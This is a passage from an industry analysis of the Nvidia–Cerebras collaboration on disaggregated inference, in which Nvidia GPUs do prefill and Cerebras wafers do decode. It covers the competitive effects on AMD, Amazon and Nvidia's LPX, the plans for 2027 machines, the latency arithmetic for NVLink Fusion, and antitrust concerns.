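By supporting Cerebras's wafers, Nvidia can compete to sell the GPUs used with them. Refusing to work with Cerebras wouldn't have kept the wafers out of the market. Two weeks before the collaboration, Cerebras had reported a production system in which AMD's GPUs handled prefill, and in every such system the GPU sale goes to AMD instead of Nvidia.

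Nvidia also takes little risk. If a customer gives up on the Cerebras half, the GPU racks remain useful for other work. A satisfied customer whose traffic grows needs more GPUs as well as more wafers. Dynamo, which is open source, probably brings in little money directly, but it gives Nvidia's engineers a lot of influence over how the two pools work together.

For now, the joint system hardly competes with LPX. Nvidia pairs LPX with its newer Vera Rubin racks, while the joint system starts with the GB300. An operator that has GB300 racks and wants much faster output can buy CS-3s and keep its GPUs. Nvidia may prefer that to having the customer add a separate Cerebras cluster with AMD hardware.

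Nvidia still risks losing some LPX buyers to Cerebras's wafers, and salespeople for the two systems could end up talking to the same customer. Supporting both could be a hedge, because Nvidia doesn't yet know which kind of decode machine most customers will want. LPX reached full production only in August, and Nvidia has published no measurements of it on very large models.

#### Cerebras' argument in March

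Cerebras used to describe disaggregated inference as a threat to Nvidia. In its March post on splitting the GPU, Cerebras argued that when different chips can compete at each stage, no single supplier controls the whole system, which "starts to chip away at NVIDIA’s end-to-end dominance". It also described Nvidia's Groq deal as an attempt to catch up.

The December agreement supports part of this argument. Nvidia now helps customers buy another company's machines for decode, which makes mixing suppliers easier. However, Nvidia supplies the GPUs and the coordinating software, and it can still supply everything from its own product line.

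Which company benefits more will depend on whose chips are easier to replace. Cerebras can already use AMD's GPUs or Amazon's chips for prefill, so a customer who mainly wants wafers can make those suppliers compete with Nvidia on price. A customer who mainly wants Nvidia GPUs can consider LPX or SambaNova's chips instead of the wafers. Cerebras' best protection is the wafers' speed on very large models. If LPX or a later GPU comes close to that speed, Cerebras will be easier to replace than Nvidia.

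### The 2027 machines

The companies plan to extend the design in 2027 to the Vera Rubin NVL72 and to Cerebras' CS-4 and CS-5.

Nvidia has a reason to welcome faster Cerebras wafers, because each one needs more GPUs to handle its prefill. The CS-4 has about six times the memory bandwidth of the CS-3. If its total output across all users rose in proportion, the 5.8 GPUs per CS-3 in the earlier example would become about 36 per CS-4, or half a GB300 rack. Faster GPUs would reduce that number.

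The CS-4 is also better at prefill than the CS-3, with five to six times the peak computing speed. Cerebras could process more prompts on its own machines, particularly short ones. This gives it some bargaining power over Nvidia and AMD, provided its promised improvement in efficiency applies to prefill as well as decode.

The new generation removes the separation between the joint system and LPX, so an operator buying Vera Rubin racks in 2027 will be able to pair the same GPUs with either LPX or a CS-4 for decode. This will allow a much cleaner comparison than is possible now and test whether Nvidia is willing to recommend a partner's machine over its own.

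There are no figures for the CS-5 yet. Two generations of Cerebras machines in one year is an ambitious schedule, so the CS-5 may arrive late in 2027, or the companies may only have begun the engineering by then. A delay at either company could also leave the other's new machine ready before its counterpart.

### What NVLink Fusion and MGX would change

Nvidia and Cerebras are still exploring both technologies. Neither would make much difference to the present design, but NVLink Fusion could matter a great deal if the companies split each layer between the machines.

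The present design takes 36 milliseconds to send Kimi K3's cache for a 100,000-token prompt at 400 Gb/s (50 GB/s). At 150 GB/s, the most that one CS-3's external connection can receive, it would take 12 milliseconds. A faster link could save about 24 milliseconds per step, or 1.2 seconds over a 50-step task.

With attention–FFN disaggregation, the delay of each crossing matters more than the bandwidth. Suppose K3's 24 full-attention layers each need a round trip between the GPUs and the wafers:

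| Delay each way | Added to every token | Share of the time available at 1,000 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 microseconds | 240 microseconds | 24% |
| 2 microseconds | 96 microseconds | 10% |
| 1 microsecond | 48 microseconds | 5% |

If NVLink Fusion brought the delay down from 5 microseconds to 1, the split would become practical at speeds where an ordinary network makes it unattractive. (The 1-microsecond figure is an illustration, since neither company has given one for this link.)

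Cerebras could build the connection in two ways. It could replace the card that now translates the wafer's signals into Ethernet with one that translates them into NVLink. That should be quicker to develop, but the wafer would keep its narrow external connection and the translation would still take time. Or it could design NVLink into a future wafer, which is harder because Cerebras can't add circuits only at the wafer's edge.

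Fast electrical links work only over short distances, so the machines would also have to be close together. If Cerebras built its systems to MGX, Nvidia's rack standard, an operator could plan the space, power and cooling for both machines together. Cerebras would have to redesign its racks, including their cooling, but it could then sell more easily to sites built for Nvidia equipment.

#### Dependence on Nvidia

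Cerebras takes a greater commercial risk with NVLink than with MGX. KVPortal currently uses Ethernet, which works with GPUs from any supplier, so Cerebras can pair the same CS-3 with AMD hardware if Nvidia raises its prices or has no GPUs to sell. NVLink is Nvidia's own technology, so Cerebras would presumably need a license and technical help to use it. If Nvidia changed the link in a later generation, Cerebras might have to change its wafers too.

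A system that split every layer over NVLink would be especially hard to move to another company's GPUs. Replacing the GPUs in the present design means adapting the cache transfer. In the split system, the GPUs would help generate every token, so a slower link to the new GPUs could lose much of the speed that customers were paying for. Cerebras could limit this risk by keeping the Ethernet version available, but it would then have to develop and test two designs.

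MGX is an open standard, so using it should give Cerebras more freedom, but it could also help competitors. An operator whose racks all follow one format could more easily replace a Cerebras machine with a competitor's.

### What changes for AMD and Amazon

AMD loses its advantage as the only major GPU maker paired with Cerebras. In July, *Nvidia paid $20 billion for SRAM decode* (Amir, 2026) contrasted Nvidia's deal for Groq's technology with AMD's choice to get the same kind of decode through a partnership. The partnership presumably cost AMD much less, but it didn't stop Cerebras from working with others. A little over four months later, Nvidia had its own decode machine and a partnership with Cerebras.

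AMD keeps a lead in practical experience, since its GPUs already handle prompts for Cerebras' customers. It can also compete on price, because the GPUs affect the speed users notice less than the wafers do. The larger threat to AMD is that Cerebras, which has limited engineering time, could develop new features first for Nvidia and its larger customer base, leaving the AMD version behind. Cerebras would make this more likely by adopting NVLink Fusion, which AMD's GPUs couldn't use.

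The collaboration affects Amazon mostly by changing what its rivals can offer. Amazon planned to sell access to Cerebras's wafers in Bedrock together with its own Trainium chips, and now any cloud company with GB300 racks can build something similar. In March, Cerebras named Oracle and Microsoft's Azure among the clouds moving toward disaggregated inference. Both have since signed agreements with Cerebras, but it isn't clear whether either will use the Nvidia design.

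Amazon has less reason to worry than AMD because it can fall back on Trainium3SR, its new low-latency chip. That chip makes the Nvidia deal more valuable to Cerebras, which will need other ways to reach large customers if Amazon eventually runs decode on its own hardware.

### The competition question

Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal objected to Nvidia's deal with Groq because they believed it removed a competitor without a formal purchase. Part of their concern also applies to Cerebras, though their letter wasn't about that company. Groq and Cerebras both built SRAM-based machines that could beat GPUs at decode. Nvidia has hired Groq's leaders, and it now has a multiyear agreement with Cerebras.

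The two deals differ in that Cerebras remains a separate public company with its own management, products and customers, and continues to work with AMD and Amazon. The agreement may even increase competition in the short term, because it gives operators with Nvidia GPUs an alternative to LPX for decode.

The concern would be stronger if the agreement limited Cerebras' work with other chipmakers, or if Cerebras came to rely on NVLink and Nvidia could set the price and conditions for using it. The companies haven't disclosed the financial terms, so outsiders can't rule out either problem. They also can't tell whether Nvidia has promised to buy from Cerebras or invest in it. Either commitment would give Nvidia more influence over a company that competes with one of its own products.
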